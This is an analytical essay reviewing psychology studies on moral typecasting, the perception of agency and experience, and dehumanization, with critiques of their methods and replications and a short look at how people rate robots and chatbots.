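Gray and Wegner tested whether people carry a role over from one event to the next. They gave 101 people a story in which Michael and Jeffrey compete for a promotion, and Jeffrey hides a vial of cocaine in Michael's desk to get him fired. Afterwards, in separate stories, both men short-change a waitress, and both trip and scrape their hands. They report that participants blamed Michael less than Jeffrey for cheating the waitress and thought Michael felt more pain from the fall.

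The averages they report don't fit this unless they reversed the scale. They give 3.76 for blame and 4.27 for pain, and say that they used the same scale as before. On that scale, 3.76 would mean that participants blamed Michael more, and 4.27 would mean that Jeffrey felt more pain. A reversed scale is the most likely explanation because both averages are on the wrong side of 4, but the article doesn't mention one.

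Even with the scale reversed, each average is only about a quarter of a point from "can't decide." A simpler explanation for the blame result is that Jeffrey has just shown he is dishonest, so people have good reason to think worse of him when he cheats someone else. Pain from a scraped hand is a better test, because planting cocaine is no evidence of how sensitive someone's skin is. But participants had also rated Michael as extremely sad about losing his job, and they may think everything hurts more when a person is miserable.

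### A teacher on a train

The last of these experiments tested whether people also see someone differently depending on who he is with. In the scenario, David, a high school science teacher, shares a train cabin with Alex. Some of the 76 participants were told that Alex was a decorated Red Cross pilot who had probably saved hundreds of lives, and the rest that he was an eleven-year-old orphan, scared and alone, on his way to an institution. Terrorists board the train and torture everyone, and the passengers eventually overthrow them. Participants rated how much torture David and Alex could each withstand, and how responsible each was for the revolt.

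Participants rated David, the teacher, as more sensitive to pain when he was paired with the pilot (2.07 on a four-point scale) than with the orphan (1.54). They also gave him less of the credit for the revolt when he was paired with the pilot (2.07 against 2.46). Gray and Wegner's explanation resembles dyadic completion, in that people see David as the patient when he is paired with the pilot.

An ordinary contrast effect would explain these results just as well, without a theory of morality. A man of average height looks short next to a basketball player, and the scores suggest that participants were likewise judging each passenger against the other one in the cabin. David's sensitivity score beside the pilot (2.07) was about the same as the orphan's (2.05), though presumably nobody believes that a grown man would break under torture as easily as an eleven-year-old. It is even less surprising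 that the adult got more credit for the revolt, because if the passengers beat the terrorists and one of the passengers is a child, the adult must have done more of the work.

Still, this experiment comes closest in the series to comparing an ordinary adult with someone far more capable, and participants did see the ordinary adult as more fragile. But the pilot was superior in courage and good deeds, and nothing in the story made him more intelligent than a science teacher. The question about torture, like the one about ice water, also measured endurance. And the judgments came from onlookers, while the worry about a superior mind is how it would see the less capable party.

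### What Gray and Wegner doubted

Gray and Wegner list several limits of their work. All the situations were hypothetical and almost all the measures were judgments, so the surveys provide little evidence of what people would do or feel if they met someone in Michael's position, with coffee on his lap. They also worried about demand effects, in which participants guess what the researchers hope to find and answer accordingly. The coffee story is open to this problem because it gives no information about which man felt more pain, so participants who want to give a sensible answer can only go on the fact that Jeffrey took the lead.

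However, it isn't obvious how that fact should affect the answer. Someone trying to please the researchers could as easily have guessed that the braver man was the more sensitive one. Gray and Wegner make a similar point about another study, in which participants assigned more pain to saints than to ordinary people. It is hard to see why anyone would think the researchers wanted that result.

The researchers say they asked side-by-side questions partly because pretests had shown that some of the effects were harder to detect without a direct comparison. So a person who hears only about one man's good deeds may not think of him as any less sensitive to pain. This limits what we can conclude from the surveys about Michael and Jeffrey. It matters less for the survey about the tray of glasses and the one about Matthew and Chris, in which the researchers compared the answers of separate groups.

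### Attempts to repeat the results

The result of the survey about the tray of glasses was one of 28 findings that Klein and colleagues tried to reproduce in Many Labs 2, a project with 15,305 participants from 36 countries and territories. Before collecting data, the team chose one main result to test for each finding and submitted the plan for peer review, so they couldn't pick a favorable result afterwards. Half of the findings clearly held up, including the one from the tray survey.

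In the main result for moral typecasting, 8,002 people in 60 samples again saw the adult as much more responsible than the child (*d* = 0.95, against 0.80 in the original). This shows only that people hold adults more responsible than small children, which nobody doubted. It is not evidence about pain, although people usually cite it as the replication of moral typecasting.

Klein and colleagues did test perceived pain as well, as a secondary result. The averages below are on seven-point scales.

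| Question | Gray and Wegner: adult | Child | *d* | Klein and colleagues: adult | Child | *d* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| How responsible was he? | 5.29 | 3.86 | 0.80 | 5.41 | 3.77 | 0.95 |
| How intentional was it? | 4.05 | 3.07 | 0.53 | 3.62 | 2.73 | 0.50 |
| How much pain did he feel? | 4.63 | 5.76 | 0.85 | 4.66 | 5.44 | 0.62 |

The effect on pain was about a quarter smaller than in 2009, but the replication measured it much more precisely, with a margin of error of about 0.05. Ratings of the child and the adult differed clearly but overlapped a lot. A *d* of 0.62 means that if you picked one person at random from each group, the one who rated the child would give the higher pain rating about two times in three.

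The effect on responsibility was statistically significant in 95% of the samples, and its size was similar in Western, rich, democratic countries and elsewhere. Klein and colleagues don't report the same breakdown for pain.

The replication used the original design, so it has the same weaknesses. In both studies, either an adult hurts a child or a child hurts an adult, so the attacker's age changes along with the victim's. The replication's sample of 8,002 people makes the estimate precise, but the result doesn't show why the child seems to feel more.

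Gray and Wegner's other surveys are less well supported, mainly because nobody seems to have published a direct replication of them. The replication atlas of the Framework for Open and Reproducible Research Training, a group that promotes open science, lists only Many Labs 2 in its entry for Gray and Wegner.

Qinyu Xiao, then a master's student at the University of Hong Kong, and Gilad Feldman, who supervised the work, planned to fill this gap. The abstract for *A Registered Replication Report for the moral typecasting effect* describes direct replications in three studies with five parts, and an extension of the original work. The paper was to be a registered report, which means a journal reviews the plan and provisionally accepts the article before the researchers collect data. The abstract has blanks for the number of participants and the results.

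Xiao gave the reasons for the project in a poster, *A Registered Replication Report of Moral Typecasting Effect*. The original studies had too few participants, and they often measured a whole concept with a single question, which makes the usual statistical tests less suitable. Xiao also thought that Gray and Wegner hadn't fully tested their claim that good and evil agents have the same effect, and wanted to find out whether people typecast groups as well as individuals. Xiao wrote that nobody had replicated the 2009 studies, which is true of most of them but overlooks Many Labs 2. The answer could also matter in practice, because people who think that those who do good feel less may fail to notice when doctors burn out.

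No results from this project appear to have come out by December 2026. Xiao moved to Vienna for a doctorate in August 2022 and now studies cooperation and conflict between groups, according to the University of Vienna's *Qinyu Xiao*. Projects can stall for many reasons, so the lack of results doesn't suggest that the replication failed.

Other researchers have applied typecasting to new questions. For example, the review *A feminine advantage in the domain of harm* uses it to explain why people more easily picture men as perpetrators and women as needing protection. Such applications assume that a person in one role is hard to see in the other, and the evidence for that still comes mostly from surveys of 38 to 101 participants. The evidence that people think a child feels more pain than an adult is much stronger, but people could think this without typecasting anyone.

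## Is it lack of intelligence that matters, or lack of moral responsibility?

Observers see both small children and Matthew, the man with an intellectual disability, as less intelligent and less responsible than most adults, so the surveys about them can't show whether lower intelligence or lower responsibility makes someone seem easier to hurt. Two other studies by Gray and Wegner come closer to an answer because they tried to separate general agency from moral agency. If general agency alone made people seem less sensitive, typecasting would have nothing to do with morality.

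### A restaurant bill and a business trip

In one of these studies, 103 people read about Michael and Jeffrey, the two men from the coffee stories. Half read that Jeffrey got Michael to walk out of a restaurant with him without paying. The others read that Jeffrey got Michael to book particular flights with him for a business trip. In both versions, the two men then tripped and scraped their hands on the sidewalk, and participants judged who felt more pain. They used the same scale as before, where answers below 4 meant Michael and answers above 4 meant Jeffrey.

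Participants thought Jeffrey acted more intentionally than Michael in both stories, by about the same amount (5.51 for the bill and 5.30 for the flights). But they thought Michael felt more pain only after the unpaid bill, where the average answer was 3.47. After the flights it was 4.09, close to "can't decide." Gray and Wegner concluded that taking the lead makes a man seem less sensitive only when the act is a moral one.

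The two pain ratings differ by 0.62 points, and chance alone would produce a gap that large about 3% of the time. Which story people read explained only 4% of the variance in their answers.

The argument depends mostly on the result for the flights, which is the less secure of the two because failing to find an effect among about 50 people doesn't show that there is none. Given the spread of the answers, the true average could be anywhere from about 3.7 to 4.5. The lower end is a little over a quarter of a point from the middle of the scale, which is about the size of the effect that Gray and Wegner counted as evidence for typecasting in the story about the hidden cocaine.

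Choosing flights is also a very mild form of general agency. It takes no strength or courage, whereas walking out on a bill takes some nerve. Participants may have thought Jeffrey was bold in the restaurant, and that bold people don't fuss over scraped hands. The researchers checked that the two acts seemed equally intentional, but not that they seemed equally daring, so the study doesn't rule out that moral agents just seem tough. It also provides very little evidence about intelligence, since neither story makes one man cleverer than the other.

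### A chief executive and a secret psychopath

The other study made the contrast much starker. Michael was now the chief executive of a large software company, who had worked his way up from the mail room. Jeffrey worked in a nursing home and was secretly a psychopath who loved hurting people and animals. Thirty participants compared the two men and thought Michael was more powerful (1.77), determined (1.70), dominant (2.60) and daring (3.23), and that Jeffrey was more capable of evil (5.33).

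Another 35 people read that both men were out walking one night while a murderer was on the loose, and guessed which was more likely to be the victim. They tended to choose Michael (2.77). Gray and Wegner argued that if general agency made people seem less like victims, participants would have chosen Jeffrey, who had less of it.

But the men differed in both power and cruelty, which would affect participants' choices in opposite ways. Suppose that power makes a man seem one point less vulnerable and cruelty makes him seem three points less vulnerable. Participants would then choose Michael, even though his power made him seem less vulnerable. The result suggests that cruelty mattered more than power, but power may still have mattered. It probably does, because in research on politics by Womick and colleagues, both the far left and the far right rated chief executives as less vulnerable than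 immigrants.

Participants could also have expected the murderer to choose Michael for ordinary reasons. A rich executive has money and perhaps enemies. A man who enjoys violence is presumably more prepared for it, and some participants may have suspected that Jeffrey was the murderer. None of these reasons involves a judgment about which man would suffer more. Gray and Wegner defended the question by arguing that being a patient means, at its most basic, being able to receive a moral act. That definition is reasonable, but it makes the study hard to compare with the ones about pain.

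Typecasting assumes that a wrongdoer seems high in agency. In the six studies of *Perceiving the agency of harmful agents*, however, participants ascribed less agency to people and corporations that did harm than to neutral or benevolent ones. Yet the participants who rated Hitler and Ted Bundy expected broken glass to hurt the two men relatively little. If both findings are right, people can see someone as low in agency without seeing that person as especially sensitive. This fits Gray and Wegner's view that blame and praise drive the effect, and it suggests that a lack of ability may not be enough to make a being look vulnerable.

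### What this would mean for someone who is merely less clever

If only moral agency reduces perceived sensitivity, then two people who are equally responsible for their actions should seem equally sensitive, even if one is much more intelligent. An ordinary adult, for example, wouldn't seem easier to hurt than a brilliant one who had done nothing especially good or bad. The claim that a lack of intelligence by itself makes beings seem more able to suffer would then be false.

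Intelligence could still matter indirectly. Participants presumably held Matthew less responsible because of his disability, and seeing him as less responsible may have made him seem more sensitive. But this depends on the observer treating the lack of intelligence as an excuse. People excuse a man with the mental functioning of an eight-year-old, but they don't usually excuse an accountant who robs a bank just because the judge is much more intelligent.

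Gray and Wegner left the question open. They wrote that it would be surprising if judgments about moral agents and patients were unrelated to general strength and weakness.

### Attention to the body

Two years later, Gray, Knobe and colleagues (2011) did find a trade-off without any moral difference, in *More Than a Body*. They were studying objectification, the idea that people who focus on someone's body see that person as a mere thing. They suspected that a focus on the body instead leads people to see a different kind of mind, with less agency and more experience, and called this a redistribution of mind.

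In the first experiment, 159 people saw a photo of a student called Erin or Aaron, showing either just the face or the face and upper body. They rated the student's mental capacities compared with the average person's, on a scale from 1 to 5. Another experiment used portraits of ten adult film actors, each photographed in the same pose with and without clothes. More than 500 people from several countries each rated one portrait. An experiment with 66 people used three pictures of the same actress: clothed, naked, and in a sexual pose from a film cover.

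| Picture | Agency | Experience | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student: face only | 3.23 | 3.38 | 3.31 |
| Student: face and upper body | 2.90 | 3.65 | 3.28 |
| Ten actors: clothed | 3.26 | 3.18 | 3.22 |
| Ten actors: naked | 2.92 | 3.28 | 3.10 |
| One actress: clothed | 2.92 | 2.91 | 2.92 |
| One actress: naked | 2.76 | 3.18 | 2.97 |
| One actress: sexual pose | 2.58 | 3.45 | 3.02 |

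In every set of pictures, participants attributed less agency and more experience to the people in the more revealing picture. But in the largest experiment, agency dropped by 0.34 points while experience rose by only 0.10, so participants saw less mind overall in the naked actors rather than only redistributing it. Gray and colleagues reply that the opposite movement of agency and experience explained more than four times as much variance as the overall drop. That is a good reason to think the trade-off was real, even though agency fell much more than experience rose.

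The measure of experience was also weak. In the experiment with the students, answers about pleasure, hunger and desire were barely correlated, so the researchers dropped hunger. That left only pleasure and desire. Someone who seems more interested in pleasure doesn't necessarily seem easier to hurt. The experiments with the actors are more relevant because they included pain and fear.

The judgment people are asked to make can direct their attention to the body, just as a person's clothes can. In another experiment, 28 people looked at pairs of equally attractive women's faces and judged one woman in each pair on how professional she seemed and the other on how attractive she was. They then saw the woman they had judged on attractiveness as having relatively more capacity for feeling and less for planning and self-control. The shifts were small, about a quarter of a point on a scale five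 points wide, but the photos were the same in both conditions, so differences between the women can't explain them.

In the experiment closest to Gray and Wegner's, 83 participants read descriptions of two men. Michael has double-jointed wrists, type A-positive blood and a heart rate of about 80. Jeffrey remembers names by linking them to other words, and makes a mental map when he drives somewhere new. In one story, both men walked out of a restaurant without paying, and in another, a mugger attacked them both. On a scale from −2.5 (Michael) to 2.5 (Jeffrey), participants tended to blame Jeffrey more (0.34) and to think the mugger harmed Michael more (−0.42).

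These two men did not differ morally, so this result counts against the claim that only moral agency matters. Gray and colleagues describe the redistribution of mind as a more general version of moral typecasting. Their explanation is that people tend to contrast a reasoning mind with a body full of sensations and passions, so thinking about one draws attention away from the other.

However, these experiments do not show that people see more feeling in someone because that person seems less intelligent. All of them drew attention to the body, which people closely associate with pain and pleasure. That focus could raise perceived feeling and lower perceived agency without either change causing the other. Even the written descriptions differed in two ways, because Michael's left out Jeffrey's memory tricks and added unusual wrists, which a reader might well imagine a mugger twisting. None of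 the studies used the better test of describing the same body in both cases and making one man much less intelligent but just as responsible for his actions.

### Beings that seem to have more of both

Participants also rated how attractive the ten actors were. Those who found an actor more attractive tended to ascribe both more agency (a correlation of 0.23) and more experience (0.20) to that actor. Removing an actor's clothes in the same experiment moved the two ratings in opposite directions, so agency and experience don't always trade off.

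When people compare very different beings, the two qualities usually rise together. Tzelios and colleagues found that a single scale was enough to capture the ratings, whether participants rated one being on every capacity before moving to the next or rated every being on one capacity at a time. In *Expanding the Mind Club*, a conference abstract on this research, Tzelios, Williams and Bliss-Moreau add that they also tried forcing the ratings into two factors. The factors roughly matched agency and experience, but the second had an eigenvalue below 1, so it explained less variance than a single question.

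That result partly reflects how few questions there were. In the 2007 survey, which covered 18 capacities, the contrast between Experience and Agency had an eigenvalue of 1.46, or about 8% of the variance. Three of the four studies by Tzelios and colleagues used only six capacities, so a contrast of the same relative size would have had an eigenvalue of 0.49 and failed the test. The two sets of data may be quite consistent, with most of the differences in the amount of mind and a small part in the kind.

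Weisman and colleagues give a different reason to doubt a simple trade-off. They sort capacities into three groups, body, heart and mind, and each contains some agency and some experience. The body group includes hunger and pain, but also having intentions and free will. The researchers think this may reflect the way living things move of their own accord. People who doubt that a being can start its own actions may therefore also doubt that it can feel pain. Intelligence isn't a single quality in this scheme either. A being could be bad at remembering things and pursuing goals, which belong to the mind group, without seeming less capable of pain or guilt.

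People may divide up the minds of the young differently again. When American adults judged infants and children in *Beliefs About the Development of Mental Life*, bodily sensation was again separate from cognition and control, but distress, helplessness and frustration formed a separate group. Someone might think an infant is especially helpless and easily distressed without thinking its skin is more sensitive, but answers to a question about pain could reflect both beliefs.

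The best evidence on artificial minds is the survey in *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars*, in which 975 Americans each rated 13 of 26 entities on scales from 0 to 100. The researchers treated the capacity for pain and pleasure as experience, and measured patiency by asking how wrong it would be to harm the entity and how much moral concern it deserved. Patiency in this sense is closer to moral standing than to the sensitivity that Gray and Wegner measured.

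Among the 14 AI systems, each extra point of perceived experience was associated with 0.43 points more patiency, and each extra point of perceived agency with 0.20 points more. For the other 12 entities, which included animals, a river and a corporation, the figures were 0.43 and 0.13. So in both groups, entities seen as having more agency were also rated higher in patiency, though the link was weaker than for experience.

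An ordinary adult came first on all four measures, with 94 for agency, 97 for experience, 94 for moral agency and 95 for moral patiency. Typecasting would lead us to expect the toddler, who was also on the list, to come first for experience and moral patiency. The adult's lead may not mean much, because the averages were so close to the maximum and because the question about pain included emotional pain, which a toddler might seem to have less of. But it does suggest that the results depend on what the question asks. People may think that an adult can feel more kinds of pain, but that the same cut hurts a toddler more.

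Some of the averages do look like typecasting. Jennie, a robot puppy, had the lowest agency of the AI systems (22) but the highest experience (17) and patiency (36). Cicero, a program that plays the strategy game Diplomacy, had the highest agency (39) and was near the bottom for patiency. The statistical model gave each system its own baseline, so the positive figure for agency mostly reflects disagreements between people about the same system. People who saw more agency in Cicero than others did also tended to think it deserved more concern. The difference between Cicero and Jennie, however, probably has a lot to do with Jennie looking like a puppy.

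### How the choice of beings changes the answer

Gray and Wegner proposed a 45-degree rotation that replaces agency and experience with total mind and the contrast between experience and agency. The same rotation works for the ratings of individual beings. If *E* is a being's experience score and *A* is its agency score, total mind is (*E* + *A*)/√2. The contrast, (*E* − *A*)/√2, measures how far the being leans toward being a patient.

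The scores below are invented, on a scale from 0 to 10, to show how this works.

| Being (invented scores) | *E* | *A* | Total mind | Patient-leaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infant | 9 | 2 | 7.8 | 4.9 |
| Adult | 8 | 9 | 12.0 | −0.7 |
| Robot | 1 | 4 | 3.5 | −2.1 |

The correlation between agency and experience depends on which beings a researcher compares, even if people's ratings of each being stay the same. The adult has more agency but less experience than the infant, which suggests a trade-off. But the adult has more of both than the robot. Across all three, the correlation is weakly positive, at 0.13. Adding a rock that scores zero on both raises it to 0.49. Replacing the robot and the rock with a five-year-old who scores 8.5 for experience and 6 for agency makes it almost exactly −1.

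Multiplying *E* by *A* gives half the difference between the squares of total mind and patient-leaning. If all the scores are measured from their averages, the covariance of agency and experience is therefore half the variance of total mind minus half the variance of patient-leaning. The correlation has the same sign as the covariance, so it is positive when the beings on a list differ more in how much mind they seem to have than in what kind, and negative when the reverse is true.

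In the data from Weisman and colleagues, for example, the correlation between remembering things and feeling pain depended on which beings participants judged. Multiplying the two capacities' loadings on each factor and adding up the products gives roughly this correlation. The loadings imply a correlation of about −0.15 when participants judged only a beetle or a robot, but about 0.5 when the study used 21 beings, from a stapler to an adult. The robot presumably seemed better than the beetle at remembering and worse at feeling, and this difference affected the correlation much less once people were also judging staplers, mice and children.

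So the results of Gray and Wegner and those of Tzelios and colleagues don't contradict each other. But the rotation also shows that a trade-off on the patient-leaning scale would prove little about a less intelligent being. Suppose the invented adult's agency fell from 9 to 4 while experience stayed at 8. The patient-leaning score would rise from −0.7 to 2.8, so the adult would look more like a patient than an agent without seeming to feel any more than before.

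Whether that helps depends on what people respond to when they decide whom to protect. If they respond to perceived feeling, the adult gets no extra protection for being less capable. In *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars*, less capable beings got slightly less moral concern than others that seemed to feel as much. By its figures for entities other than AI systems, a being that scored 50 points lower on agency would get about 6.5 points less moral concern out of 100.

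## When are the weak seen as lesser instead?

People have done far worse to those they thought incapable of reason than rate them a few points lower on a scale of moral concern. Racist writers compared Africans to apes, and the ideologies behind the genocide in Rwanda likened Tutsis to vermin. Such beliefs persist. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes attempts to measure the belief that some groups are less evolved than others, and calls the results alarming. In *Dehumanization*, Haslam (2006) reviewed research on many such cases and asked what people deny to others when they treat them as less than human.

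### Animals and machines

Haslam answers that humanness has two senses. One covers uniquely human traits, which people think set humans apart from other animals, such as reasoning, self-control, refinement and a moral sense. The other, human nature, covers traits people think are typical of humans, whether or not other animals share them, such as emotion, warmth and curiosity. A typical trait need not be distinctive. Wings are central to most people's idea of a bird, for example, but bats have them too. In three studies by Haslam and others, participants rated personality traits in both senses. The traits that seemed uniquely human were no more likely than others to seem part of human nature, and sometimes less likely.

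Dehumanization can therefore take two forms. One is to deny others the uniquely human traits and see them as coarse, childish or driven by instinct, like animals. The other is to deny them human nature and see them as cold, passive and interchangeable, like machines. Haslam associates the animal comparison with disgust and contempt, and the machine comparison with indifference. Critics of modern medicine often complain of such indifference, as when hospital staff process patients efficiently but take little interest in how they feel. Milder versions of both forms affect groups that face little prejudice. In a test of automatic associations, people linked artists with animals and businesspeople with robots.

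In-Mind's *Human, or Less than Human?* matches uniquely human traits with agency and human nature with experience. Gray and Schein tie moral responsibility to perceived agency and moral rights to perceived experience. Together, these ideas imply that dehumanization should take away protection only when someone seems like a machine, because machines can't be hurt. Someone who seems like an animal should get less blame but at least as much protection, as a dog does.

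The history that Haslam reviews fits this prediction badly. People whom propagandists compared to rats and parasites got no sympathy, although rats presumably feel pain. Part of the reason may be that these comparisons suggest danger more than stupidity. Comparing the same people to puppies probably would not have had the same effect, but rats spread disease, and Haslam notes that such images often present the victims as a source of contamination.

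Phillips notes in *'They're Not True Humans'* that perpetrators often credit the victims they dehumanize with uniquely human traits. An antisemite who believes in a secret Jewish conspiracy, for example, must think that Jews are good at planning. Phillips argues that people can see others as human in one sense but not in another, and that they deny someone's humanity largely because of beliefs about moral character. If so, some of the worst dehumanization has little to do with seeing others as weak.

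Bastian, Laham and colleagues (2011), in *Blaming, praising, and protecting our humanity*, studied much subtler differences in perceived humanness. In two studies, they tested whether blame, praise, moral concern and support for rehabilitation depend on uniquely human traits, such as rationality, and on traits of human nature, such as emotional warmth. Blame depended more on uniquely human traits. Park and Park (2015), in *Observing Social Exclusion Leads to Dehumanizing the Victim*, cite this work as evidence that people who seem to lack traits of human nature may also seem undeserving of moral care.

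This is roughly what typecasting predicts, but the perceived capacity to feel may not be the reason. Human nature in Haslam's scheme includes warmth, curiosity and even a kind of agency, since people who lack human nature seem passive. An observer could withhold care from a cold person simply because coldness is unattractive, while still believing that the person can suffer.

### Stupid prisoners and spiteful ones

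Bastian, Denson and Haslam (2013) found in *The Roles of Dehumanization and Moral Outrage in Retributive Justice* that the more participants dehumanized a criminal, the harsher the punishment they supported. The researchers measured two forms of dehumanization by asking, for example, whether the criminal seemed to lack self-restraint, "like an animal," or seemed cold, "like a robot." The result held for both forms. If people blame others less when they lack reason, we would expect participants to want lighter sentences for criminals who seem irrational, not harsher ones.

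But every human trait in that measure is desirable, so a participant who disagrees that a mugger is refined and intelligent may just dislike muggers. In *Attribution of undesirable character traits, rather than trait-based dehumanization, predicts punishment decisions*, Brennan, Enock and Over (2024) addressed this by adding undesirable human traits, such as arrogance and bitterness. Most people don't think animals can be arrogant, so an arrogant criminal is in this sense more human. If dehumanization leads to harsher punishment, participants should give him a lighter sentence.

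Brennan and colleagues first checked that they could reproduce the original result. They asked 100 participants to read about five violent crimes, including a stabbing with a broken pint glass. Participants' ratings of the criminals' reason, refinement, civility and morality explained 27% of the variance in how harshly they wanted to punish them.

Another 130 people read the same stories. Half rated the criminals from 0 to 100 on desirable human traits, and half did so on undesirable ones. Each extra point for desirable traits, such as being civilized, was associated with 0.58 points less punishment, and each extra point for undesirable traits, such as being arrogant, with 0.73 points more. When the two groups were combined, seeing more human traits in the criminals did not predict punishment. Brennan and colleagues found similar results for thieves.

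These results are correlations, but an experiment on parole varied how prisoners were described. Each of 136 participants read about four prisoners and rated their support for paroling each one from 0 to 100. Support averaged 78 for a prisoner described as cultured, civilized, sophisticated and moral, and also 78 for one described as energetic, trusting, genuine and curious. It averaged 50 for one described as uncultured, unrefined, unsophisticated and stupid, and 28 for one described as corrupt, controlling, arrogant and bitter.

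Participants were much more lenient toward a stupid prisoner than toward a malicious one, which fits the idea that people forgive a lack of ability more readily than a bad character. But they were still 28 points less lenient toward the stupid prisoner than toward the likeable ones. The experiment had no prisoner with a neutral description, so it isn't clear how much of that gap is a penalty for stupidity. Participants may also have been thinking about who would cope outside prison, in which case the ratings are a poor measure of sympathy.

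### When people see little feeling in the weak

Observers who think someone has little ability to reason sometimes don't see a capacity to suffer either, although the typecasting reply to the worry about a superior mind depends on their seeing one. Haslam quotes O'Brien's account of how people once described those with intellectual disabilities, then called feeble-minded. The account lists their "presumed insensitivity to pain" along with criminality and a lack of reason. Racist stereotypes of "savages" also included poor self-control, weak reasoning and an unusual tolerance of pain.

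Gray and Wegner found the reverse when participants rated Matthew, the man with a severe intellectual disability, as more able to feel than an ordinary man. One difference is that the participants had nothing to gain by thinking Matthew less able to feel, whereas a slave owner or the director of a crowded asylum did. The descriptions also cover whole groups, while Matthew was an individual with a name and a story.

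Self-interest doesn't explain every case, though. Infants are the standard example of beings that can feel but do little, yet until the 1980s surgeons operated on many newborns with little or no anesthesia. This was partly because they feared the drugs would kill the infant, and partly because many doctors believed a newborn's nervous system was too immature to feel pain properly. These doctors were trying to save the infants' lives, so they plainly thought infants mattered. Their mistake came from a theory about which nervous systems can suffer. Someone who knows a great deal about minds could make the same kind of mistake about any creature whose mind seems primitive.

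People in a vegetative state are more helpless still. In the 2007 survey, a man in this state scored near the middle for feeling, but Kurt Gray and other colleagues later found that people can see such a patient as having less mind than a dead person. Perhaps many people imagine the mind survives death but think of the patient as only a body. A complete lack of agency doesn't reliably make someone seem more able to feel.

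Victims don't always seem more sensitive either. Park and Park showed 218 South Korean undergraduates what looked like a recording of three young women playing an online ball game. In the fair version, each player got the ball a third of the time. In the other, two players threw the ball to the third twice, then ignored her for the rest of the 30 throws. Participants then rated the excluded player and one of the players who had excluded her.

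Observers rated the excluded player lower on human nature than the same player in the fair game. Park and Park conclude that observers subtly dehumanize a victim of exclusion, and they suspect that doing so helps observers explain the exclusion and excuse their own failure to step in.

The choice of traits makes this conclusion doubtful, however. The positive traits were active, curious and fun-loving, after Park and Park dropped "friendly" and "helpful" because the answers didn't fit well with the rest. A woman who hardly ever gets the ball can't look very active. The negative traits were impatient, impulsive and jealous, so the scoring counted participants as dehumanizing the victim if they thought she wasn't a jealous person.

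Participants also answered questions closer to those in the typecasting experiments. Agency here means self-control, morality and memory, and experience means sensitivity to pain, fear and hunger. For blame, participants rated how responsible the player would be if she bumped into someone, and how intentional the bump would be. All the averages are on seven-point scales.

| | Excluded player | Same player in fair game | Excluding player | Same player in fair game |
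|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agency | 4.51 | 4.27 | 3.15 | 3.97 |
| Experience | 4.02 | 4.03 | 4.49 | 4.25 |
| Blame for bumping into someone | 2.74 | 3.28 | 4.31 | 3.53 |
| Easy to take advantage of | 4.66 | 4.23 | 4.00 | 4.20 |

Participants blamed the victim less and the excluder more, as typecasting predicts. Contrary to the theory, being left out made the victim seem slightly higher in agency and no more sensitive. Participants did think that others could easily take advantage of her, so they saw her as vulnerable but not as especially able to feel pain, fear or hunger.

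Being left out of a ball game is a very mild injury, and participants might have credited a victim of violence with more feeling. Park and Park also suggest that participants may have used the agency questions, which all concerned admirable abilities, to compliment the victim and criticize the excluder. That would help explain why the largest change in agency was a drop of 0.82 points for the woman who did the excluding.

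### Muggers, pranksters and cigarette companies

Mansur Khamitov, Jeff Rotman and Jared Piazza studied this drop in wrongdoers' perceived agency in *Perceiving the agency of harmful agents*. They had expected it because research on dehumanization suggests that people see wrongdoers as irrational and lacking in self-control. Typecasting implies that people would instead see wrongdoers as having more agency.

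Their participants were American adults recruited online, 60 to 114 per study. Each participant read about one person or company and rated its agency by answering seven questions about capacities such as planning, memory and self-restraint. The questions about moral standing included how wrong it would be to harm the target and how much it deserved protection. The table gives the averages for five of the six studies, on seven-point scales.

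| Target | Agency | Moral standing |
|---|---|---|
| John helps the poor at night | 5.95 | 6.12 |
| John works in retail | 5.06 | 5.89 |
| John mugs people at night | 3.35 | 4.02 |
| David, a vegetarian, volunteers at an animal shelter and nags his friends about meat | 5.29 | 6.06 |
| David, a vegetarian, dislikes the taste of meat | 5.65 | 6.03 |
| David, a vegetarian, secretly puts very hot sauce in people's hamburgers | 4.44 | 4.46 |
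| Company makes less harmful cigarettes | 4.79 | 4.81 |
| Company makes cigarettes | 4.19 | 4.96 |
| Company makes more harmful cigarettes | 4.03 | 4.07 |
| Ryan teaches seventh grade | 5.86 | 6.33 |
| Ryan stole his clients' investments | 4.14 | 4.13 |
| Ryan tried to hijack a bus with a knife | 3.60 | 3.94 |
| John mugs someone because he needs food | 3.79 | 4.63 |
| John mugs someone for fun | 3.26 | 3.80 |

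The worst offender in each study scored lowest for both agency and moral standing, including the taxi driver in the sixth study, who tortured stray cats and dogs. In the four studies that included someone who had done nothing wrong, that person scored higher for agency than the wrongdoers.

Khamitov and colleagues argue that wrongdoers lose moral standing partly because they seem to have less agency. They tested this with mediation analysis, which here estimates how much of the effect of wrongdoing on moral standing goes through perceived agency. In the study of John the mugger, each step from helpful to neutral to harmful lowered his moral standing by about 1.11 points, of which 0.48 points (43%) went through agency. The same calculation for the next four studies gives shares from about 21% for the cigarette company to 81% for the taxi driver.

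If this is right, it counts against the typecasting reply, because less agency would mean less protection. But mediation analysis can't establish whether one rating affects the other when the researchers vary only whether the target does harm. Contempt for a mugger, for instance, could lower both.

Dislike is one possible explanation. In the taxi driver study, the difference in moral standing was no longer statistically significant once the researchers adjusted for how much participants liked the driver. But the adjustment isn't very informative, because participants' ratings of harmfulness and liking had a strong negative correlation (−0.90). The comparison between vegetarians is a better test. Participants liked the nagging volunteer much less than the David who just disliked meat, but thought he deserved the same protection, so people don't seem to withdraw moral standing from someone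 merely for being annoying.

Other results suggest that agency matters less than the mediation analysis implies. Participants attributed less agency to the ordinary cigarette company than to the maker of less harmful cigarettes, but no less moral standing. In the last study, some participants imagined that John had mugged their mother, and others that he had mugged a gang member. The first group rated his moral standing 1.2 points lower, but his agency about the same. Anger at someone can evidently reduce the protection people think he deserves without making him seem less capable.

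That study also measured perceived feeling. Participants thought the man who mugged for fun was less able to feel than the man who needed food (4.81 against 5.23), and also lower in agency. The two ratings had a correlation of 0.62 across participants. When Khamitov and colleagues added perceived feeling to their analysis, agency no longer explained any of the difference in moral standing. A broader measure of dehumanization, which included seeming cold, shallow and unrefined, did explain it.

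Piazza, Landy and Goodwin (2014) had earlier studied the same question about animals. In *Cruel nature*, they argued that researchers had paid too little attention to harmfulness when explaining moral standing. They found that people ascribe less moral standing to harmful beings than to neutral or benevolent ones. Among animals, the difference depended on how harmful their character seemed, not on their agency, which in that work meant the ability to pursue goals effectively. Someone might therefore care less about a venomous snake than about a harmless one, even if the two seemed equally capable.

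Typecasting also predicts that people will see less capacity for suffering in a villain, so a mugger's loss of protection is consistent with it. The disagreement is about whether the villain seems high or low in agency, which depends largely on what "agency" means.

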